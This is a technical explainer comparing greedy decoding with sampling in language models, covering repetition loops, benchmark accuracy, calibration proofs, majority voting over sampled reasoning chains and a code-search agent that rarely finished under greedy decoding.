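If a model is repeating a 20-token sentence and each token has a probability of 0.99, sampling at T = 1 produces ten more copies with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the probability has risen to 0.9999, sampling continues the loop for 3,000 tokens about 74% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the loop token when it is the most probable one, even if its probability is only 0.4. The loop ends only if another token becomes more probable, and each repetition makes that less likely.

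Chen and Wang gave eleven instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sentences repeated up to 200 times. They report the log-odds of the token that continues the repetition, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the token's probability, as a median over positions and sentences. After 200 copies, the median ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B, a probability of 99.75%, to 18 in Gemma-2-9B, where the chance of any other token is about one in 66 million.

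Even top-p sampling can get stuck repeating a sentence. With p = 0.9, a token whose probability reaches 90% is the only candidate, so if every token in the sentence reaches that level, sampling cannot leave the loop. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were stuck in this way throughout their last ten copies. Greedy decoding would also be stuck on these passages, because a token with 90% of the probability is always the most probable. Sampling at T = 1 without truncation was never stuck.

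The researchers began these measurements with a loop they wrote themselves, so the results explain why models stay in loops but not how often models enter them.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Greedy text would be unlike human text even if it never looped. The earlier example of a coin biased towards heads showed that the most probable sequence of many tosses is rare. A less biased coin shows more clearly where the rest of the probability goes.

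Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, so 100 heads is about 11 million times more probable. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, so the chance of getting 60 heads is about 8%. The chance of getting between 55 and 65 heads is about 74%.

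In information theory, the typical set is the set of sequences that together make up nearly all the probability. Their average probability per toss is close to the value that the coin's entropy predicts. The coin has an entropy of 0.673 nats, so a sequence with exactly 60 heads has a perplexity of exp(0.673), or about 1.96. The sequence of 100 heads has a perplexity of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which is too low for a typical sequence. GPT-2's greedy text has a perplexity of 1.50, against 12.38 for human text, so it is also too low, by a much larger margin.

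Aboulalaâ concludes from this that greedy decoding can make a collection of texts use a word far too often, even when each use is defensible on its own. If a word is the right continuation in 45% of contexts of a certain kind, sampling writes it in about 45% of them, while greedy decoding may write it in all of them.

Unlike words in a text, coin tosses are independent, so nothing in the example corresponds to a loop. The coin's probabilities are also exact, while a language model's are estimates. If GPT-2's distribution had matched human writing, sampling at T = 1 would have produced text with a perplexity near 12.38 instead of 22.73. The excess came from unlikely tokens, whose combined probability the model overestimated, and from the confusing contexts those tokens created. The coin example therefore shows why the most probable text is untypical, but it doesn't show that plain sampling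 gives good text.

### What human raters preferred

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) tested the link between probability and quality in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They generated 100 sentences of equal length from the same context, with a wide range of probabilities, and asked crowdworkers to rate each one from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, and the most probable sentences were of very low quality. The researchers call this the likelihood trap.

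In a larger test with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues compared temperature, top-k and top-p sampling at several settings, using nearly 10,000 passages and more than 38,000 paired ratings. Top-p sampling scored best, and sampling from the full distribution scored below every more cautious setting, including greedy decoding. Each passage had only 30 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop to develop. Greedy decoding's worst results appear in longer text.

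### Translations and stories

How much maximising probability harms the text also depends on the task. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared eight decoding methods on five tasks, using a model suited to each task. The study scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. For dialogue and summaries, five people rated each text on an eight-point scale. For stories, the table gives the share that ended in a loop, because looping was the main failure.

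| Task and measure | Greedy | Beam search, 5 beams | Top-p, p = 0.85 | Sampling at T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to English translation, BLEU | 40.1 | 41.0 | 29.4 | 17.4 |
| Dialogue, human rating | 4.66 | 4.50 | 3.91 | 3.33 |
| News summaries, human rating | 3.67 | 5.24 | 3.98 | 1.83 |
| Stories, share ending in a loop | 98.5% | 90.7% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In translation, greedy decoding was nearly as good as beam search and much better than every sampling method. In dialogue, raters scored it about as high as beam search. On summaries, it did slightly worse than top-p sampling, and beam search did best. On stories, however, raters nearly always ranked the best output of the deterministic methods below all the sampled ones. On every task except storytelling, fewer than 1% of outputs ended in a loop.

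In translation, the source sentence determines most of what the output should say. Only a few tokens fit at each step, and an unlikely one is probably a mistake. Each word also has to account for some part of the source, which gives the text a direction and a natural place to stop. A story prompt leaves most of the text open. Many different next sentences would fit, each with a modest probability, and copying the previous sentence can become the single most probable option.

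Even in translation, searching for the most probable output works only when the search is approximate. The most probable output is often no text at all, and greedy decoding and narrow beam search usually miss it.

The comparison is imperfect because each task used a different model. The translation model was trained on sentences paired with their translations, while the story model was a small or medium GPT-2 adapted to stories. Part of the difference between the tasks therefore comes from how the models were trained. This matters for later models because instruction tuning also trains on pairs, each with a request and a suitable answer.

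### What changed after GPT-2

Later models are larger, train on more and cleaner text, and usually go through instruction tuning. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, separated some of these factors by running greedy decoding on several families of models. They asked for more facts than exist, such as a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, and labeled each answer correct, repeated or invented.

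Small models mostly repeated themselves. Among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same way, larger ones gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less. Longer training had the same effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mainly repeated facts after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, and later versions did so progressively less. Instruction-tuned models repeated less than their base versions. One likely reason is that they are more likely to produce the end-of-text token, so they can stop when they run out of answers.

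As repetition declined, invented facts increased. When Ivgi and colleagues asked Pythia models about made-up people, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Sampling also reduced repetition, but it produced more false answers. When a strong model lacks the relevant facts, its greedy output can therefore be fluent but false, where a weaker model would repeat itself.

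The evidence on cleaner data is more mixed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes an experiment in which Huayang Li's group trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training reduced the repetition, so data is one cause of looping.

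Vera Zúñiga's measurements suggest that repetition in the training data is not the only cause of repetitive output. He gave 17 models only the last two tokens of text, took the most probable next token, and repeated this from 96 random starting pairs. Eight of the models tended to end up repeating one token forever. Of four model families trained on the same large collection of text, only Pythia did so, and removing duplicates from Pythia's training data made little difference. The test is far from normal use, however, and the effect vanished in four of the six models he checked with the last 16 tokens as input.

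The 2019 prediction that size alone would not solve the problem was therefore too pessimistic about size, since larger base models do repeat less. It was more accurate about the training objective, because much of the improvement in everyday use seems to come from instruction tuning, which changes what the model trains on. For example, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that reasoning models looped on competition mathematics at temperature 0, while some of their instruction-tuned counterparts barely did.

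### Where repetition persists

Chen and Wang found more looping in structured output, such as JSON records, tables and logs, than in prose. With the sampling settings that each model's developers recommend, Qwen3-4B looped on 0% of the prose prompts and 21% of the structured ones, and Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% and 16%. Each line of a table or list of records usually has the same form as the previous one, which probably makes it easy for the model to copy the content as well.

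Without truncation, raising the temperature reduced looping. At T = 0.6, 53 of Qwen's 360 structured outputs and 40 of Llama's looped until they hit the 3,000-token limit. At T = 1, the counts were 24 and 0. The comparison did not include greedy decoding, but the trend suggests that it would loop even more often.

Larger models still fall into these loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes tight loops that were most visible in the two largest models it tested, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Several of the models also produced numbered lists that kept going while repeating the same answer. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found no significant link between looping and model size. On LoopBench, a test for looping, two Qwen3 base models looped 21% and 22% of the time, nearly always by repeating digits, although they seldom looped on two ordinary benchmarks. This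 conflicts with the result of Ivgi and colleagues, probably because the tests differ and a larger model's extra knowledge helps it fill a list but not end a string of digits.

Models also loop when they have little to respond to. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs when models were given no set topic, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

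Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, used a deployed language model to explain the code of financial software. In 75% to 80% of runs the model got stuck repeating a rule, a method name or the closing line of a diagram, and a job that normally took 28 minutes took between 40 and 160. They blame greedy decoding for the model's failure to escape these loops. Beam search removed the loops when it was set to stop after finding enough finished answers, but without that setting 60% of runs still looped. Further training on pairs of good and repetitive answers also worked, but took 15 to 18 hours of GPU time for each type of loop.

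A simpler remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Under greedy decoding, a penalty ends a loop only if, at some position, it is larger than the gap between the loop token's logit and that of the best alternative. A fixed penalty of 1 therefore does little once the gap has grown to 6 or more at most positions. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, such a penalty left at least 77% of the repeated passages stuck under top-p sampling. A penalty that grows with each repeat does end loops, but it can also suppress useful repetition. DRY, a popular version, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse expressions. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. Strong penalties can also damage stock phrases. At one setting in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops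 in LLMs?*, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

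## Instruction-tuned models on benchmarks: one greedy answer against one sampled answer

Instruction-tuned models loop much less than GPT-2 did, so the choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters mainly for accuracy. A benchmark usually scores one answer per question, and the tester chooses whether the model produces it greedily or by sampling.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this choice matters for seven instruction-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times by sampling from the full distribution at T = 1. The lead in the table is the greedy score minus the average sampled score, averaged over the seven models.

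| Benchmark | Content | Sampled runs | Models on which greedy decoding led | Average greedy lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 164 short programming problems | 128 | 7 | 15.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 hard, mostly technical requests | 16 | 6 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 school mathematics word problems | 128 | 7 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions | 32 | 6 | 0.9 |
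| MixEval | 4,000 questions with short answers | 16 | 5 | 0.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 simpler open-ended requests | 16 | 1 | −0.4 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in 32 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead was largest on programming, where one wrong token can make a whole program fail. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% across 128 sampled runs. The best and worst sampled runs were 18.3 points apart, so the greedy run must have beaten all of them.

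Some of the small leads are less certain. The study reports two greedy scores for Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Redux, 64.4% and 61.0%, and the average sampled score of 61.7% lies between them.

On AlpacaEval, sampling scored higher than greedy decoding for six of the seven models, although for four of them the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the sampled scores. Song and colleagues suggest that sampling is better suited to easy, open-ended requests. Their results on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, support this only in part. On the creative tasks in WildBench, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other for two models, but Qwen2-7B scored 39.6 with greedy decoding and 31.4 with sampling.

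The decoding rule can also change which model ranks higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B narrowly beat Llama-3-8B when both used greedy decoding (23.7 against 23.5) and lost when both sampled (16.1 against 18.4).

Greedy decoding can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a boy's parents pay $60 for ten karate classes and will not sign him up again if the classes end up costing more than $10 each. He can miss four, because $60 pays for six classes at $10. Qwen2-7B gave the right answer with greedy decoding and a wrong one in 89% of 128 samples. But the greedy solution divided $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted 6 from ten as if it were a number of classes.

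A set of sampled answers can still contain a better one than the greedy answer. For each question, Song and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best of Llama-3-8B's samples. This raised the model's scores above GPT-4-Turbo's on MMLU-Redux, GSM8K and HumanEval, beating its greedy scores by at least 34, 16 and 25 points.

Those gains come from picking the best sample with the answer key, so they overstate what a user could achieve, especially on multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options 32 times would hit the right one at least once 99.99% of the time. Without the key, a user can choose by voting among the samples or by using a reward model, which is trained to score answers. On GSM8K, using a reward model to choose among only eight samples lifted Llama-3-8B above GPT-4-Turbo, but this still fell far short of picking with the key.

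### How the lead depends on temperature

Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 is a weak baseline for judging greedy decoding, because many systems use a lower temperature or discard unlikely tokens. La Rosa (2026) varied both temperature and truncation in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. The study tested thirteen open instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam with ten options.

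Ten of the models ran under eight decoding settings:

- greedy decoding;
- plain sampling, with no tokens discarded;
- top-p at 0.95;
- top-k at 40;
- min-p at 0.05, which keeps tokens with at least 5% of the top token's probability;
- top-nσ at 1, which keeps tokens whose logits are within one standard deviation of the highest logit;
- top-p and min-p again, this time applied before the temperature instead of after it.

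Under plain sampling, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. The table gives MMLU-Pro scores for six of the models that ran under all eight settings.

| Model | Greedy | Plain, T = 0.7 | Plain, T = 1 | Plain, T = 1.3 | Top-nσ, T = 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% | 48.8% |
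| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 26.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 38.0% | 59.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.0% | 42.0% | 41.3% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.5% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

Across both benchmarks, greedy decoding beat plain sampling on the first four models in the table by an average of 4 points at T = 0.7, 6 at T = 1 and 24 at T = 1.3. For the other six models that ran under all eight settings, the choice made little difference at ordinary temperatures, with greedy decoding ahead by an average of less than one point at T = 0.7 and T = 1. Its average lead was about three points at T = 1.3.

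At T = 1.3 the fragile models lost accuracy because far more of their texts ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. The share of wrong answers did not rise. One Llama-3.1-8B text opened with a sensible method for valuing a company's inventory and ended in a string of unrelated words. Of that model's 150 MMLU-Pro texts at T = 1.3, 19 ended with a properly stated answer. Of those 19 answers, 78.9% were correct, the same accuracy as greedy decoding on the same questions.

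Post-training is at least part of the cause. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes lost half as much accuracy as Llama between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3.

Truncation rules, which discard unlikely tokens, helped only where accuracy had already fallen. On the six robust models, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at T = 0.7 or T = 1, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. On the fragile models at T = 1.3, every rule helped, and top-nσ raised Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro score by almost 42 points.

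Top-p helped that model much less, raising its score only to 16.0%. At a high temperature, top-p keeps more of the unlikely tokens. When La Rosa applied top-p before the temperature, the score was 37.5%. Top-nσ avoids the problem by keeping the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature scales the standard deviation of the logits and the gaps between them by the same factor.

With 50 questions per benchmark, each greedy answer counts for two points, so differences of a few points could be noise. Gemma's higher score with sampling at T = 1 may be an example. The collapses in score are much too big to be noise. The MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, although three models showed a similar pattern on a second set covering all 14 subjects.

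### Ten rounds of writing and describing code

The 2024 programming result also looks different with later models and other settings. *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) had models write a Python function from a description, describe the function in words, and write it again from their own description. The loop stopped when the code failed its tests or after ten rounds. Averaged over thirteen models and five runs, models lasted 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

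A small loss of accuracy per round would build up over ten rounds, so this near-tie is good evidence that sampling reduced accuracy very little at the temperature used. But Fang and colleagues also scored the same models at four fixed temperatures, on a scale that gives extra weight to long runs. The average score fell steadily, from 6.45 with greedy decoding to 6.40 at T = 0.2, 6.28 at 0.4, 6.18 at 0.6 and 5.99 at 0.8.

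Weaker models accounted for most of the fall. At T = 0.8, CodeQwen1.5-7B dropped from 6.34 to 4.78 and Llama-3.1-8B from 2.64 to 1.25. The six best models, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, all stayed within 0.2 of their greedy scores. In 2024, Song and colleagues found a similar pattern on HumanEval, where sampling lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by 5.5 points and the six open models' scores by between 12 and 27. Strong models likely put so much probability on correct code that sampling rarely produces anything else.

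### Why the most probable answer should win

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. Suppose a calibrated model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Always choosing the first is right 70% of the time. Sampling chooses the first answer 70% of the time and is then right 70% of the time, and the same reasoning applies to the other two:

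0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

Sampling is therefore right only 54% of the time. It sometimes picks an answer that the model itself considers less likely to be correct.

The same holds for any set of probabilities. Write p₁ for the largest and rᵢ for the chance that a decoding rule picks answer i. The rule is right with probability

Σᵢ rᵢ pᵢ ≤ p₁ Σᵢ rᵢ = p₁

because no pᵢ is larger than p₁ and the rᵢ add up to 1. No way of drawing a single answer at random can beat always taking the most probable one, whatever the temperature or truncation rule. It can only tie, by drawing solely among answers that share the top probability. Lowering the temperature moves sampling towards this limit. In the example, T = 0.5 changes the chances of picking each answer to 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, and accuracy rises from 54% to 65%.

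Calibration also limits how large the greedy lead can be. Sampling at T = 1 is right with probability at least p₁², so the lead is at most p₁ − p₁², which is never more than 0.25, or 25 points. The lead is small when the model is nearly certain and zero when two answers tie at 0.5 each. Llama-3-8B's lead of 26.7 points on HumanEval is slightly above this limit, so calibration alone probably does not explain it.

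The proof is about whole answers, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. When the answer is a single letter, choosing the token is the same as choosing the answer. For longer answers, *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) examines which decoding rules are best if the model's next-token probabilities are exactly right. If the aim is to produce one correct output, any rule that sometimes draws a worse output falls short of the best possible accuracy.

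Greedy decoding can fall short too, since it may miss the most probable text. Trauger and Tewari proved that no efficient method finds the best output for every distribution. They also ran simulations with small random models. When they scored outputs by the number of wrong tokens, greedy decoding missed the best output about 10% of the time, even for short sequences with very uneven probabilities. It generally did better when they scored each whole output as right or wrong.

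### A theorem and its test on questions about images

Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so the useful question is how much error the argument can tolerate. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, give an answer. Write q(a) for the probability the model gives to an answer a, and p(a) for the true probability that a is correct. Let a₁ be the greedy answer and s an answer drawn by some sampling rule. The calibration error of each method is its average distance from the truth:

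E₁ = average of |q(a₁) − p(a₁)|

Eₛ = average of |q(s) − p(s)|

Greedy accuracy is the average of p(a₁), which cannot be lower than the average of q(a₁) minus E₁. In the same way, sampling accuracy cannot be higher than the average of q(s) plus Eₛ. Greedy decoding is therefore at least as accurate whenever

average of q(a₁) − average of q(s) ≥ E₁ + Eₛ

Greedy decoding is guaranteed to do at least as well as sampling if the greedy answers' advantage in confidence is at least as large as the two calibration errors combined. In the example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.54 = 0.16. The guarantee holds with errors of 0.10 and 0.05, but not with two errors of 0.10.

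The theorem also has a second condition, which is enough without the first:

average of q(a₁) − E₁ ≥ average of (1 + q(s)²) / (2q(s)) − Bₛ/2

Here Bₛ is the average of (q(s) − p(s))² / q(s), a version of the Brier score, which measures calibration. The fraction on the right is never below 1, so the condition can hold only when Bₛ is large, meaning the sampled answers are badly calibrated.

Either condition is enough for greedy decoding to be better, but it may still be better when neither holds. In that case, the theorem does not identify a better alternative.

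Chen and colleagues compared greedy decoding with six kinds of sampling on visual question answering, where a model answers short questions about an image, typically with a letter, a number, a colour, or yes or no. They tested three models on three benchmarks at three temperatures. Greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the standard deviation in 24 of the 27 combinations. The comparison favoured sampling, because the researchers reported each sampling method at whichever setting scored best on those same questions.

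The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored higher with greedy decoding than with sampling at T = 0.7 on two benchmarks. It scored 83.1% against 81.1% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and 45.4% against 43.0% on MMMU, which has questions from many academic subjects.

On ChartQA, the probabilities assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The researchers ranked the five most probable answers to each of 1,920 questions and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. The top answer had an average probability of 87.6% and was right 86.2% of the time. The second averaged 7.8% and was right 7.4% of the time, so sampling it instead of the top answer usually replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

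They also examined 177 cases in which greedy decoding was right and top-k sampling was wrong. Only 2.5% of the sampled answers were near misses with the same meaning. Many were far off, such as 26,000 instead of 2.6, or "Yes" instead of 79.

Anyone with a few labelled examples can use the first condition to choose a decoding rule in advance. Chen and colleagues estimated it for top-k sampling from 200 ChartQA training questions. For k from 2 to 5, the left side exceeded the right by 0.05 to 0.28, which correctly predicted that greedy decoding would beat sampling on a separate set of 1,920 questions.

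The exception was LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model whose top answers were less well calibrated. On MMMU at T = 1, it scored 35.7% with top-p sampling and 34.8% with greedy decoding. On ChartQA, greedy decoding still led by 1.5 points, compared with 2 points for the Qwen models. We would expect this pattern from the theorem, but three models are too few to establish it.

The theorem also applies to text-only tasks. On MMLU, the same Qwen model scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and at most 72.5% with any sampling method at T = 1.

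### Where the argument stops

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models giving short answers were reliably calibrated but instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, were not. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

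Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models are trained. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions of the training text. Pretraining therefore tends to remove such errors, but instruction tuning has other objectives. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also traces poor calibration to post-training.

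Greedy decoding can be just as accurate under this kind of miscalibration. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, but the answers are right 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Greedy decoding is still right 70% of the time, because the model still ranks the best answer first. Sampling is right about 65% of the time, up from 54% with calibrated probabilities, because overconfidence makes it pick the top answer more often. This may be one reason why the gap between the two methods is so small for many instruction-tuned models.

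Greedy decoding does worse than sampling when the model's most probable answer is less likely to be correct than the alternatives. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the first is right 30% of the time and the second 70%, greedy decoding is right 30% of the time and sampling 46%. Something like this may explain why Llama-3-8B did better with sampling on MMLU-Redux (50.7% against 47.8%), although Song and colleagues left the cause open.

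Long reasoning also weakens the argument, because the final answer depends on hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. Their explanation is that a model can be calibrated only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

For a model trained to reason at length, greedy decoding can be much worse than sampling. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports greedy and sampled scores within 1.7 points of each other for Qwen2.5-Math, but 12 to 18 points apart for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which fell into loops.

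Chen and colleagues had the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-Thinking sample its chain of thought and then choose its answer greedily. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, this scored 48.3%, compared with 46.1% for sampling throughout and 45.7% for greedy decoding throughout. The gains over sampling on the other two benchmarks were smaller, at 1.2 and 0.2 points. The calibration argument applies to the final step because the answer is again a short choice once the reasoning is complete.

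The argument also depends on there being one right answer. A request for a story or a birthday message has many good answers, and the most probable one may not be the best. The evidence on such tasks is mixed. Sampling had a slight advantage on AlpacaEval, but when Chen and colleagues asked for detailed image captions, greedy decoding scored 11.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and the best sampling method scored 5.8. GPT-4o judged the captions by comparing them with those of three other models.

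Trauger and Tewari point out that users may instead want fresh examples of what people might write, which sampling from an accurate model provides and a deterministic rule cannot. The benchmarks in this section score each answer separately, so a model would lose no points for giving a thousand users the same birthday message.

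## Several answers to one question: what sampling finds that greedy decoding misses

With greedy decoding, a model normally gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question, so asking again adds little. Sampling gives varied answers, and a program can count them, check them or search them for something rare. Benchmarks that score one answer per question don't measure this advantage.

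### Forty chains of thought and a vote

In 2022, researchers usually made a model reason by showing it a few worked solutions and then greedily decoding one chain of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains instead and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. It raised scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, for every model they tried:

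| Model | One greedy chain | Vote among 40 sampled chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and PaLM had to find the distance between the stops. Its greedy chain subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

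Some invented probabilities show why the vote can win. Suppose the model has three ways to open its solution:

| Opening | Probability | Then answers 25 | Then answers 40 | Then answers something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total distance | 0.40 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| First stop | 0.30 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Second stop | 0.30 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Greedy decoding starts with the total distance and answers 40 every time. That route has a probability of 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, more than any other. The three routes to the correct answer, 25, have probabilities of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.24, which add up to 0.58. One sampled chain is right 58% of the time, and a vote among 40 chains is right about 97% of the time.

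Write r for a chain of thought and a for a final answer. The vote estimates which answer has the largest total

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r, a)

where the sum runs over all chains. A calibrated model does best, as the previous section showed, by always giving its most probable answer. After a long chain, greedy decoding gives the answer at the end of one route, which may be a different one. Voting comes closer to the most probable answer by using random draws to estimate the totals.

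The vote fails when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If a wrong answer has a total probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time but a vote among 40 samples only about 23%, and more samples make it worse. The right answer can win without a majority, however. Voting raised LaMDA's accuracy by more than ten points from a greedy baseline of only 17%, probably because its wrong samples were spread over many different answers.

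Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sampled chain, and 24.9% with a vote among five sampled chains, so the gain came from the vote and not from sampling itself. Sampling also worked better than varying the prompt and decoding greedily. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 27.7% with a vote among sampled chains, but 19.2% with a vote among greedy answers to 40 orderings of the same worked examples.

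Weighting PaLM's votes by the raw probability of each chain lowered its GSM8K score from 74.4% to 59.9%. Every extra token lowers a chain's probability, so a few short chains probably dominated the weighted vote. Correcting for length raised the score to 74.1%, almost the same as with a plain count.

Questions on which more of the sampled chains agreed were more often answered correctly, so a program can flag questions with less agreement for a second look. Greedy decoding produces only one answer, so it provides no measure of agreement.

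### Voting and checking after 2025

Reasoning models can try several approaches within one chain, so voting across chains probably adds less, though researchers still use it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave models 160 short stories and asked which of two explanations best fitted each. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B answered each question 25 times and DeepSeek-R1 ten times, at the temperatures their developers recommend, and Arthur used the majority answer.

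The study mainly compared the length of models' reasoning chains, a measure of effort rather than accuracy, with 120 people's reaction times. The average length of a model's sampled chains correlated more strongly with those times than the length of one greedy chain did, at 0.55 versus 0.41 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.32 versus 0.23 for Qwen3-32B. For DeepSeek-R1 the increase was too small to be significant. Averaging reduces the noise in any single run, so the improvement may come as much from repetition as from temperature.

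When a task has an automatic check, such as tests for a program, a system can sample until an answer passes instead of taking a vote. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2026) found that the best number of attempts is often below ten, because checks sometimes accept wrong answers.

Suppose a model is right on 20% of attempts, every right answer passes, and a wrong one passes 10% of the time. Of the attempts that pass, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, are right. Unlimited attempts cannot raise accuracy above that, so a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead. Extra attempts do the most harm on problems the model cannot solve, where ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one wrong answer that passes.

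### A file-finding agent that seldom gave an answer

Greedy decoding can fail in a task with many steps by never finishing. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to explore a code repository and list the files responsible for a reported bug, so that a stronger model could fix it. They tested this agent on 450 bug reports outside its training data, with greedy decoding and with one sampled run at T = 0.9.

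| Measure | Greedy | One draw at T = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks on which the agent gave a list | 0.213 | 0.718 |
| Recall: share of the right files in each list | 0.517 | 0.426 |
| Precision: share of listed files that were right | 0.726 | 0.643 |
| Lists that included every right file | 27 | 71 |
| Find rate over all tasks | 0.1104 | 0.3058 |

The find rate is the share of tasks on which the agent gave a list, multiplied by the recall per list. That is 0.213 × 0.517 for greedy decoding and 0.718 × 0.426 for sampling. The sampled lists had somewhat lower recall, as the single-answer benchmarks would suggest. But with greedy decoding the agent gave no list on nearly four fifths of the tasks, and each of those counted as zero.

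One likely explanation is that the agent decides at every turn whether to search further or to stop and answer. In the published system it has up to 40 turns. If the probability of stopping were 3% at each turn, greedy decoding would never stop, while sampling would stop within 40 turns in 70% of runs (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). The real probability of stopping must sometimes exceed that of searching, since the greedy agent did answer 96 times.

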